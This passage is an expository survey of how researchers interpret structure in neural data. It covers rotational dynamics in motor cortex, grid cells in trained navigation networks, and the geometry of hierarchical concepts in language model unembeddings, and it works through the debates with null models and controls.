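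Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) built one in *Structure in neural population recordings*, whose subtitle asks whether such structure is "an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena". (Cunningham had helped to design jPCA.) They treated a recording as a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers with one entry for each combination of neuron, moment and condition. They computed the average for each neuron, each moment and each condition, along with three tables of covariances. The table for pairs of moments captures the smoothness of the data, the table for pairs of neurons captures the correlations that make activity low-dimensional, and the table for pairs of conditions shows which conditions evoke similar activity.

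Their surrogate data come from the maximum entropy distribution, the most random one that has these averages and covariances. The surrogates match the covariance tables on average, but an individual surrogate may not. The researchers could also build weaker versions that kept only the table for moments in time, or only the tables for moments and neurons. They fitted the dynamical model to every surrogate as they had to the recording, and computed R², the fraction of the variance in the rate of change that the model explains. If few or no surrogates reach the R² of the real data, the simple features do not account for the fit.

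Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) tested two published findings against surrogate data that preserved simple features of the recordings. The first was that the prefrontal population carries separate signals for different task variables, although single neurons mix them. The surrogates had comparable structure, so this finding was an expected byproduct of the simple features. The second was the dynamical structure in motor cortex, which was stronger than in the surrogates even when they preserved the covariances across time, neurons and conditions. Those surrogates also have the kind of smoothness that produces phantom oscillations, so smoothness cannot fully explain the motor cortex result.

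The surrogates preserve how strongly neurons vary together and how smoothly they change, but they have no consistent order of firing beyond what chance produces. Suppose neuron A follows a cosine and neuron B a sine, so that B peaks a quarter of a cycle after A. A's activity then has a positive covariance with B's activity a quarter of a cycle later. If we swap the neurons, the covariance is negative. In the surrogates the two covariances are equal on average, because none of the tables contains information about which neuron leads. The numerator of the formula for ω is a sum of such leads and lags, so it averages out to zero.

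A population can therefore pass this test just because its neurons become active in a consistent order. A wave of activity whose size and onset vary across enough kinds of reach could pass it even if no neuron influenced another. Lebedev and colleagues note that jPCA would find rotations even in pooled recordings from different monkeys, whose neurons do not form one circuit. Passing the test also does not show that the order originates in motor cortex, that the system is autonomous, or that the muscles respond to the rotating part of the activity. Churchland and colleagues thought the dynamics might involve loops through the spinal cord and other areas, and they left open whether the skew-symmetric pattern reflects the wiring.

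*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) used the same kind of three-dimensional block to compare how many basic patterns are needed to describe a recording across neurons and across conditions. Recordings from primary visual cortex needed fewer patterns across neurons, as expected if responses reflect external variables. Those from primary motor cortex needed fewer across conditions, as expected if responses reflect the population's own dynamics, and only dynamical models, among the existing ones, reproduced this result. This is evidence against simple tuning to movement features, but it does not exclude a wave. If a wave changes only in size from reach to reach, one pattern is enough to describe every reach, but many are needed to describe the neurons because they peak at different times.

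### Travelling waves and feedback

Kuzmina and colleagues explained why a wave of activity across neurons produces rotation. If every neuron has the same burst shifted in time, the neurons' covariance matrix is Toeplitz, so PCA finds the same wave-shaped components that it finds along any open line. The matrix of inner products between the neurons' activities and their rates of change is also nearly skew-symmetric, which is the form jPCA fits to find rotations.

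From the eigenvalues of that table they derived a "gyration number", which measures rotation without first reducing the data to a few components, and applied it to 59 recordings from five datasets. Most recordings with reported rotations scored high. Shuffled data scored low, as did a recording made during grasping from the supplementary motor area, another region related to movement. Two other recordings made during grasping showed moderate rotation. They conclude that a wave is sufficient but not necessary for a rotation in a single condition, and that the rotations are not artifacts of jPCA but are uninformative about the system that generates the activity. The algebra supports the first conclusion well. Their claim that all the datasets contain waves rests partly on good fits of a wave model, but they fitted its parameters separately to every neuron in every condition, and almost any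 single-peaked response could be fitted well that way. Preprocessing also matters. In one of the grasping datasets, widening the smoothing window from 10 to 20 milliseconds determined whether activity in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, rotated at all.

A wave also does not explain what keeps the neurons in order. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) tested whether signals from the limb contribute. When monkeys corrected for sudden loads applied to their arms, activity rotated in both motor and somatosensory cortex. Activity also rotated in artificial networks trained on the task, whether or not they had recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into itself. Rotation is therefore poor evidence that motor cortex runs autonomously. However, feedback cannot explain all of the rotation during a reach,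 because about the first 150 milliseconds of it occur before the hand moves.

### Rotations in a robot's controller

Researchers can record only a small share of the relevant neurons in a monkey and can rarely remove specific ones. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, avoided this problem by training a recurrent network of 512 units to control a robot arm driven by artificial muscles. The network learned by trial and error and reached targets with an average error below 5 millimetres.

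The network's activity rotated, and a rotational model fit it better than it fit tensor maximum entropy surrogates. In networks without recurrent connections, activity rotated much more weakly and reaches were less accurate. A stable rotation appeared only after about 2,000 training episodes, when the arm abruptly began to reach its targets, so the architecture alone did not produce the rotation.

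Because the researchers could trace every signal to the muscles, they could also test what the rotation did. When they drove the arm with the activity along one axis of the rotation plane, the arm moved at nearly 90 degrees to the direction of the reach. They propose that the rotation corrects the path sideways. Under a null model of random directions in three-dimensional space, half would lie within 30 degrees of perpendicular to the reach, so angles near 90 degrees mean little unless they cluster much more tightly than that. The angle did depart substantially from 90 degrees when the arm had only three independent controls, which would not be expected by chance.

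The intervention is stronger evidence. Pruning the output connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation increased the reaching error more than pruning random units did. But those units may carry other signals, which pruning would also remove. The rotating subspace also explained less than 15% of the signal that drove the arm towards its target, while another set of directions explained 80 to 90%. If motor cortex works in the same way, the rotation helps to steer a reach that other activity produces, whereas Churchland and colleagues thought the rotation itself drove the movement.

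### Rotation in single trials

All the motor cortex results so far depend on averaging over trials, and an average can have a regularity that individual trials lack. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed rotational component analysis (RCA) to look for rotation without averaging over trials, in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*. RCA takes the numerator of the formula for ω, x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁, measured from the centre of the data, and searches for the plane in which its average is large compared with its variation. It does not restrict the search to the leading principal components.

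The researchers fitted RCA and jPCA to individual reaching trials and divided the average amount of rotation in one type of reach by its standard deviation across trials. In macaques this ratio was 0.89 for RCA and 0.05 for jPCA, and in humans it was 1.90 for RCA and 0.98 for jPCA. RCA has an advantage because the ratio closely resembles the quantity it maximises. The results still suggest that the rotations are not only a product of averaging. They also suggest that jPCA has trouble detecting the rotation in the macaque data because it starts with the directions of greatest variance, which mostly reflect other activity.

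Churchland and colleagues restricted jPCA to those directions so that it could not pick out a weak rotation from hundreds of dimensions. RCA removes this restriction. In recordings across the cortex of resting mice, the plane it found captured 0.6% of the variance, while the first two principal components captured 87%. A search for the strongest rotation among so many planes will always find one, so a rotation in a plane with so little variance needs independent evidence.

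The mice had learned to pull a lever after a tone that came at a random time, and their position in the RCA plane when the tone began helped to predict whether they would respond. The researchers had chosen the plane from resting activity alone, yet the probability of a response changed more steeply across it than across nearly all of 2,000 random planes, and about twice as steeply as across the jPCA plane. In sessions kept out of the fit, the position ranked a trial with a response above one without a response 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rotation is a path through combinations of brain regions and need not correspond to a wave that crosses the surface of the brain. The prediction is also a correlation, so some other state of the mouse could affect both the rotation and the response. Arousal, estimated from pupil size, predicted responses less well.

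## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

An artificial network trained on a task that animals perform can suggest why their brains are organised as they are. The best-known attempt concerns grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals. According to *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014), the locations where a grid cell fires form a periodic triangular array across all the space open to a moving animal. Each location has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers also call the array hexagonal. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the arrays have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at one or a few locations with no regular pattern.

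Neuroscientists soon linked grid cells to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to do this in simulated arenas from velocity signals alone. Some units developed grid-like maps, and others resembled the border cells and band-like cells that experimenters had also recorded. Cueva and Wei suggested that these cell types may be a natural way for a recurrent circuit to represent space efficiently. The same year, Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If grid cells appear in a network trained only to track its position, the need to track position could explain why brains have them.

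Neither network matched the brain closely. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square in square enclosures and hexagonal in triangular ones, whereas real grid cells form hexagonal lattices in square enclosures too. Banino and colleagues' units looked more hexagonal. But in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that these units scored no higher on the standard measure of hexagonal symmetry than random maps made only of low-frequency waves.

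### Stripes from simulated place cells

Many of these networks are trained to output the activity of several hundred simulated place cells rather than coordinates. Each place cell has a bump of activity around its own location. The output layer is linear, so weighted sums of the hidden units' maps have to reproduce the place cells' maps.

Sorscher and colleagues analyse this part of the problem by itself, in a theory that they first published in 2019. Divide the floor into small squares, and let P be a table with a row for each square and a column for each place cell. Let g be the map of one hidden unit, scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. With the best possible output weights, the remaining error is

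‖P − ggᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ

Each entry of Σ is the inner product of the place cells' activities at two locations, so Σ is the Gram matrix of the locations. Since ‖P‖² is fixed, the best map maximises gᵀΣg. That map is the top eigenvector of Σ, which is the first principal component of the place cells' maps.

If the bumps are identical and cover the floor evenly, each entry of Σ depends only on the displacement between two locations. The eigenvectors are then close to plane waves, which look like stripes on the floor, for the same reason that sensors on a ring give sines and cosines. Each wave's eigenvalue is its power in the map of a single place cell. For a Gaussian bump of width σ, the amplitude of a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). This is largest at k = 0, so the best map is flat.

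Sorscher and colleagues used a different target, in which a ring of inhibition surrounds each bump. One can make such a bump by subtracting a wider Gaussian of equal volume from a narrower one. The strength of each wave is then proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero at k = 0 and peaks at a wavelength that depends only on the two widths, so the researcher's choice of target fixes the scale of the pattern before training starts. Because the bumps are round, stripes of this wavelength do equally well in every direction, and so does any mixture of them. If the wider Gaussian is twice as wide as the narrower one, the formula gives a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about 7.5σ₁. This agrees with the simulations in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016), where the spacing grew by about 7.5 units for each unit of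 place field width.

### Why three waves at 60 degrees

Dordek and colleagues studied a single layer of connections from place cells to a grid cell, with a learning rule that performs PCA. They required every weight to be zero or positive because most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. Any sum of waves is negative somewhere, so the pattern needs a constant to lift its lowest points to zero. The constant takes up part of the fixed sum of squares but adds nothing to the objective, since the bumps have no power at k = 0. The best pattern therefore has shallow troughs relative to its total power.

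| Waves of equal height | Highest point | Lowest point | Constant needed | Power left in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | −1 | 1 | 33% |
| Two at right angles | 2 | −2 | 2 | 20% |
| Three at 60 degrees to one another | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

If the direction of each wave is chosen correctly, the phases of the three waves add up to zero everywhere. All three can therefore peak at the same point, but they can never all reach their lowest values together, because three half-cycles do not make a whole number of cycles. The shared peaks form a hexagonal lattice.

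Hexagonal patterns do only slightly better than stripes and square lattices. Weaker waves of shorter wavelength can fill in the troughs of any of these patterns and reduce the constant. Assuming a large floor and one sharply preferred wavelength, Dordek and colleagues proved that stripes and square lattices can then keep at most 50% of their power at that wavelength, and found a hexagonal pattern that keeps 51%. In about 1,500 simulations, the average score for hexagonal symmetry was 1.07 with the constraint and 0.30 without it. Plain Gaussian bumps gave no hexagons even with the constraint.

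Sorscher and colleagues applied the non-negativity constraint to firing rates and found that the argument extends to almost any penalty that differs between a map g and its negative −g. These penalties favour the three-wave pattern because the average of g³ is positive for that pattern and zero for stripes and squares. They trained three quite different architectures. Broad bumps without inhibition gave square lattices in all three, bumps with an inhibitory ring gave irregular patterns, and adding non-negativity to the ring gave hexagons.

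The square patterns come from the enclosure's walls, because only a few slowly varying waves fit into a small enclosure, and the slowest run parallel to its sides. This may also explain Cueva and Wei's lattices, but only by analogy, since their networks output coordinates rather than place cell activity.

In this account, hexagons require a target that has a preferred wavelength and looks the same from every location and direction, and a constraint that distinguishes positive from negative activity. None of these requirements involves movement. Dordek and colleagues' network produces hexagonal lattices even though it has no velocity input and cannot track position. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that grid cells alone therefore do not imply path integration.

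### Eleven thousand trained networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, training method and target to measure how much grid cells depend on these choices. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a network counted if just one unit scored above a threshold. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so its success rate probably overstates how easily grid cells appear.

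Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian place cell activity did not develop grid cells. Grids appeared mainly with one target, a "difference of softmaxes". This target subtracts a wide Gaussian from a narrow one after dividing each by its total over all place cells, which produces a bump with an inhibitory ring. Several earlier papers had described a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids with Gaussians of equal height. The wave argument predicts this failure, because the wider Gaussian has more volume than the narrower one and the flat map is again the strongest.

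The argument predicted success less well. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians within the range where theory allows grids. One outscored the softmax networks, but two others that differed from it only in their random starting weights scored poorly.

Where grids appeared, the width of the target bumps determined the grid spacing, and almost every network had only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues then made the simulated place cells more realistic by giving each cell several firing fields and varying the sizes of the fields. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

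### The reply and what remains in dispute

Sorscher and several co-authors replied in November 2022, and *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarizes and answers the reply's main points. Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning, and argued that the unified theory already covered the failures because it specifies which targets give grids. This argument has some merit, since their 2023 paper lists non-negative firing and an inhibitory surround as essential, although its highlights mention only non-negative firing and path integration. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a theory of which targets give grids is not a theory of path integration.

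Some of the disagreement is about experiments. The reply came with code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices, but in a more complex network trained with dropout, which in this case switched off a random half of the units at a time. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network still tracked its position. The reply also reported that the softmax target works for bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, in networks as large as those in the reply, and found that grids were highly sensitive to the width.

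They also found that networks with non-negative firing developed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although the theory predicts hexagonal ones. The small margin in Dordek and colleagues' calculation may be part of the reason. Another may be that the theory derives the best map for one unit at a time, whereas training has to find maps for thousands of units together.

Results from both sides indicate that path integration alone does not produce hexagonal grids. The two sides still disagree about how well the theory predicts what a trained network will learn. The theory's relevance to the brain is also doubtful, because the firing fields of real place cells have no inhibitory ring, vary in size, and cluster near borders, landmarks and rewards.

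As another kind of evidence that their networks model the brain, Sorscher and colleagues showed that weighted sums of the networks' units predicted the maps of 778 recorded entorhinal neurons almost as well as neurons from other animals did. However, random maps with the same averages and covariances as the recordings predicted them about equally well, and so did Banino and colleagues' units. The random maps are a null model much like the maximum entropy surrogates used for motor cortex. Because they also fit the recordings well, a good fit is not evidence for the navigation mechanism.

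### What tracking position adds

Path integration does explain a different feature of grid cells, which is that the lattices in a module line up. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review two decades of theory and consider this feature separately from why the lattices are hexagonal. Models based only on the wave argument produce hexagonal lattices, but some are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others, whereas in a real module they all line up. When modellers add path integration, the trained lattices line up too.

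Shifted copies of the same lattice make it easy to update a position. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the cell that should fire next is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This holds everywhere the first cell fires. If the firing locations were irregular, a network would have to learn the effect of each step separately for each combination of active cells. However, an aligned module is an inefficient code for position alone, because locations one lattice period apart produce the same activity in every cell. Aligned modules are therefore much better evidence for path integration than hexagons are.

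Brains also have several grid-cell modules, each with a different spacing. According to Dorrell and Whittington, a model develops multiple modules on its own only if its training objective stops rewarding it for separating locations that are already easy to tell apart. They know of two such models, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues that was trained without simulated place cells as targets.

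Other modellers have also done without inhibitory rings. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network, all constrained so that equal steps in any direction move the network's activity by equal distances. Dorrell and Whittington show that a related objective, which preserves distances only between nearby locations, also favours a single wavelength. The wave argument therefore applies beyond the disputed target, but in each case the modeller still has to make some choice that sets the wavelength.

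Dorrell and Whittington believe the field has largely agreed that grid cells efficiently encode position in a way that supports path integration. But *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* (2025) argues that existing mechanistic models do not explain why grid cells exist, and proposes that the cells encode trajectories.

It is also unclear whether trained networks use their grids to path integrate. When Sorscher and colleagues ablated the most grid-like units, position estimates became much worse, while ablating the least grid-like units had little effect. But they estimated position from the simulated place cells, which receive input directly from the grid units, so the ablation could have damaged the output rather than the tracking. Later studies that Dorrell and Whittington review found that band-like units track position in such networks, which can path integrate without their grid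 cells. One analysis suggests that the networks track movement along two directions separately, then build grids from the results because the training objective rewards grids. If so, the grids do not contribute to path integration.

### When the eigenvectors are an explanation

The eigenvector account invalidates the original inference from trained networks to brains. The hexagonal patterns in these networks come from the training target and the non-negativity constraint, and they also appear in a network that never navigates.

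The account does more than redescribe the lattices, because it predicts their spacing, explains why some targets produce squares or irregular patterns, and rules out hexagons for targets with no preferred wavelength. It is the best available explanation of the grids in these networks, but it is incomplete, since many networks that meet its conditions have no grids.

An explanation of grid cells in the brain would need to identify something in the brain that supplies the matrix. In older models, called continuous attractor networks, the connections between neurons could supply this matrix. Neurons on a sheet excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. The eigenvectors of the connection matrix are again waves, the connections amplify one wavelength most, and the limits on firing rates again favour hexagons. As Schaeffer and colleagues note in their 2022 paper, the equations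 are nearly the same as those for the trained networks. But Σ describes similarities between target outputs, while the attractor model's matrix describes physical connections that drive the activity, which an experimenter can look for or disrupt.

Evidence of this kind favours the attractor models. The models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioural states, and recordings have confirmed this. They also require cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement, and that send output to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that such cells exist and that connections estimated from spike timing show the predicted shift. In mice, removing a type of glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. Sorscher and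 colleagues caution, however, that it is hard to disturb grid cells without affecting their neighbours. No one has yet reported a network trained to navigate that develops these direction-sensitive grid cells and uses them to update its position.

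## Perpendicular concepts and simplices in language models

Researchers have also found right angles between concepts in language models. These angles depend on the coordinates that researchers choose after training to measure them, whereas the grids in navigation networks depended on the shape of the target, which researchers chose before training.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a language model represents a narrow category, such as mammals, as the vector for animals plus a step at right angles to it. Categories on the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and a higher-dimensional counterpart for more. The same year, other researchers got similar pictures from lists of random words.

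### Why the step should be perpendicular

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has an unembedding, a vector that the model uses for output. The model scores each token by taking the inner product of its unembedding with the final state of the residual stream. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Adding a vector v to the final state therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by the inner product of v with the difference between their unembeddings.

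Park and colleagues treat a concept as the set of tokens with some attribute, so "mammal" is narrower than "animal" because every mammal token is also an animal token. They require that adding the animal vector make animal words more likely without favouring one kind of animal over another. If adding it changed the odds between "dog" and "parrot", the vector would also carry information about mammals and birds. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector. All other words must also share a single inner product with it, which is zero under a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that its inner product with each animal word equals that length squared.

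The right angle follows from this requirement. Write A for the animal vector and M for the mammal vector. The step M − A makes mammals more likely relative to other animals, which the animal vector must not do, so

A · (M − A) = 0

The mammal vector itself is not perpendicular to the animal vector, because it contains the whole animal vector. By similar arguments, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors, and each step down the hierarchy is perpendicular to the step before. All of this follows from a definition, so it doesn't show whether a real model has vectors that meet that definition.

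### Whitening

Rescaling the axes can change the angles between vectors. Whitening rescales a set of vectors so that their variance is 1 in every direction. The two neurons in the first example had variance 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so whitening divides the component along (1, 1) by 3 and leaves the component along (1, −1) unchanged. The input directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) from one of the wirings are 37 degrees apart before whitening and exactly perpendicular afterward.

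Park and colleagues want this effect for concepts. They use a "causal inner product", meaning one that makes two concepts perpendicular if each can vary freely without the other, as the sex of a person and the language of the text can. They estimate it by whitening the unembeddings γ(y) of all tokens y:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average of γ)

Subtracting the average and whitening do not affect the model's predictions. Subtracting the average shifts every score by the same amount, and the opposite rescaling of the residual stream cancels the whitening. We therefore cannot determine from the model's behaviour which coordinates are correct. The choice matters a great deal, because Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when they subtracted the average without whitening.

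### Tests on Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2B, a Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and unembeddings of 2,048 numbers. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words all have high and similar scores. The result resembles the average of the words' vectors.

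The researchers fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors, and shuffling removed that similarity too. Both results are good evidence that words with related meanings have related unembeddings.

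The main prediction also held. For most noun categories, the parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the step from parent to child. The cosine of the angle between them was close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Results for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B, were much the same.

A further test is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues added the difference between the animal and plant vectors, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream. The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. But only the softmax comes after this point in the model, so the change is the same for every input and equals an inner product computable without running the model. Park and colleagues also derived the vectors from the same words they used in the test. And although the average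 change for reptiles and mammals was small, its standard deviation across pairs of words was 1.2. In whitened coordinates, two random tokens differ by about √2, or 1.4, along any direction of length 1, so a random direction would have changed the odds between reptiles and mammals about as little.

### Right angles and simplices from random words

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger and so on. Another had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 words each, such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random ones. The figures looked much like those for animals, and their abstract calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

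They rely on two generic facts. The first is that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and rotate the coordinates so that the second is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is then the first entry of the other vector. This entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so the average square is 1/d and the standard deviation of the cosine is

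1/√d

For d = 2,048 this is 0.022, so a typical pair is within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, and 95% of pairs are within about 2.5 degrees.

Whitening makes this fact apply to a trained model. If a few directions carry most of the variance, the typical cosine is about 1/√D, where D is the measure of dimensionality from the first section. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, which raises D to its maximum of 2,048. For any whitened vocabulary, trained or random, the average squared inner product over all pairs of tokens and the average squared length are both d, so the typical pair is nearly perpendicular regardless of what the model has learned.

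The second fact concerns the convex hull of a set of points, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of three points is a filled triangle, and the hull of four is a solid tetrahedron. Four points fail to form a tetrahedron only if they lie in one plane, which has probability zero for random points in 2,048 dimensions. A fifth random point will almost never fall inside the tetrahedron, because the tetrahedron is only three-dimensional.

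Even with many more points, a random point is unlikely to lie inside the convex hull of the others. Suppose that all the points have length 1 and that one of them, x, is inside the hull. Then x equals a weighted average of the others, so its inner product with that average must be 1. But this inner product cannot exceed the largest inner product of x with any one of the others, which is only about 0.09 even among 10,000 random points. So x cannot be inside the hull, and any small set of categories will form a simplex, whatever words they contain.

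The size of the simplex is more informative than its shape. A reader of the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* suspected that ChatGPT had not chosen the words in the nonsense lists randomly enough. He drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead and again got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. This is expected, because the average of 100 nearly perpendicular vectors is a tenth as long as each of them, while averaging does not shrink any component that all the words share.

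### Bleggs and rubes

Near-perpendicularity alone does not explain Park and colleagues' main result. If the mammal and animal vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the mammal vector minus the animal vector would point partly away from the animal vector, with a cosine of −1/√2, or about −0.71. The result also depends on counting every mammal word as an animal word when estimating the concept vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example with six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions.

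Suppose that whitening has made the six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. We now invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Each blegg is of a different kind: a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If each concept vector is the average of its tokens, then blegg is B = (a + b + c)/3, rube is R = (d + e + f)/3, and lant and nant are simply a and b. The predicted right angles all appear:

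- B · (a − B) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the step from blegg to lant is perpendicular to blegg.
- B · (a − b) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the difference between lant and nant is perpendicular to blegg.
- (B − R) · (a − b) = 0, so it is also perpendicular to the difference between blegg and rube.

The post adds the three tokens instead of averaging them, but adding would make the first product 1 − 3 = −2. Averaging follows Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a concept vector and makes the example work. Subtracting the average of all six tokens first would leave the tokens about 102 degrees apart instead of 90, but the three products would still be zero because the tokens remain interchangeable. Any other way of sorting the letters would also produce right angles, so we can't learn anything from them about what the concepts mean.

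Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so. Park and colleagues work out the consequence in an appendix. Suppose a parent category has N words, its child has n of them, and all the word vectors are nearly perpendicular with squared length d. Only the shared words contribute to the inner product of the two categories' average vectors, which is n × d/(nN) = d/N. The parent average's squared length is also d/N, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. The same result holds for unrelated words, such as a "child" made up of dog, sandwich and running and a "parent" that adds France, scientist and diamond.

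### Plots and controls

Some of the most striking figures plot words as points on a plane, with animals to the right and mammals in the upper right. In a comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reader objected that the axes were built from the same words that appear in the plot. Mammals help define both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they necessarily score high on both. The nonsense plots have the same flaw. If an axis is the plain average of 100 random words in 2,048 dimensions, those words score about 1 on it and all others about 0, each give or take 0.22, which is enough to produce two clean clusters. The reader later noticed that the code subtracts the animal component from the mammal vector before drawing the vertical axis, so the right angle between the axes is a result of the plotting method and not a finding.

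Kiho Park, the lead author, replied that the original experiments had lacked baselines and that a new version of the paper supplied them. He also disputed the emotion result. Golechha and colleagues had expected joy words to score negatively for sadness and found the scores scattered around zero, but they had not estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated one from their word lists and found that its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. This is ten times the standard deviation for random vectors, so the two are not perpendicular. A positive cosine fits the theory, in which both vectors contain the vector for emotion. Golechha's team remained concerned about steering, where one adds a vector to change a model's output, because subtracting the sadness vector would not produce joy.

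One new baseline paired each category with a randomly chosen parent, and the cosine was far from 0. Near-perpendicularity is therefore not the whole explanation, but the calculation that gave −0.71 had already shown this. The shuffled unembeddings were a more serious test. With all the words included, they produced right angles just as Gemma's real unembeddings did, because shuffling leaves the overlap between parent and child intact.

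Park and colleagues then estimated every vector from its own random 70% of the category's words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real unembeddings still gave cosines close to 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2, which is nine standard deviations from zero for random vectors. The formula for averages explains the shuffled result. The expected inner product of parent and child is still d/N, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because its average now covers fewer words. The cosine is then −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a third.

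This control shows that the geometry of Gemma's unembeddings is not trivial. Words in a real category share a component that any large sample of them will contain, so it matters little which words end up in which sample. The held-out words had already established this. The right angle adds limited further evidence because it follows partly from averaging. If a parent's words are divided among its children, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's averages. The steps from the parent to the children, weighted by size, must then sum to zero, and so must their inner products with the parent vector. One step can have a positive inner product only if another has a negative one. The data also show that the individual steps are each nearly perpendicular to the parent vector, which averaging alone does not guarantee.

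### Components that run from coarse to fine

If related words share a component, something must have put it there. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to the text. They measured how often pairs of words appear near each other in English Wikipedia, using

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The measure is 0 if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and it cannot exceed 2. On average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words in WordNet. The older and much simpler model word2vec, which learns one vector for each word, in effect learns the top eigenvectors of this matrix, as the next section explains. The table of Mᵢⱼ is therefore approximately the Gram matrix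 of word2vec's embeddings.

Their example is a tree of seven words. Organism has the children plant and animal, plant has the children flower and tree, and animal has the children bird and fish. On the fitted curve, M is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for words one link apart, and then 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01. Take the vector with +1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the rest, and multiply it by the matrix. The entry for bird becomes 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and the entry for fish becomes −1.80. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so its two contributions cancel. The contrast between bird and fish is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The same approach gives the other leading eigenvectors:

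| Eigenvector | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Second | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Third and fourth | Flower from tree, and bird from fish | 1.80 each |

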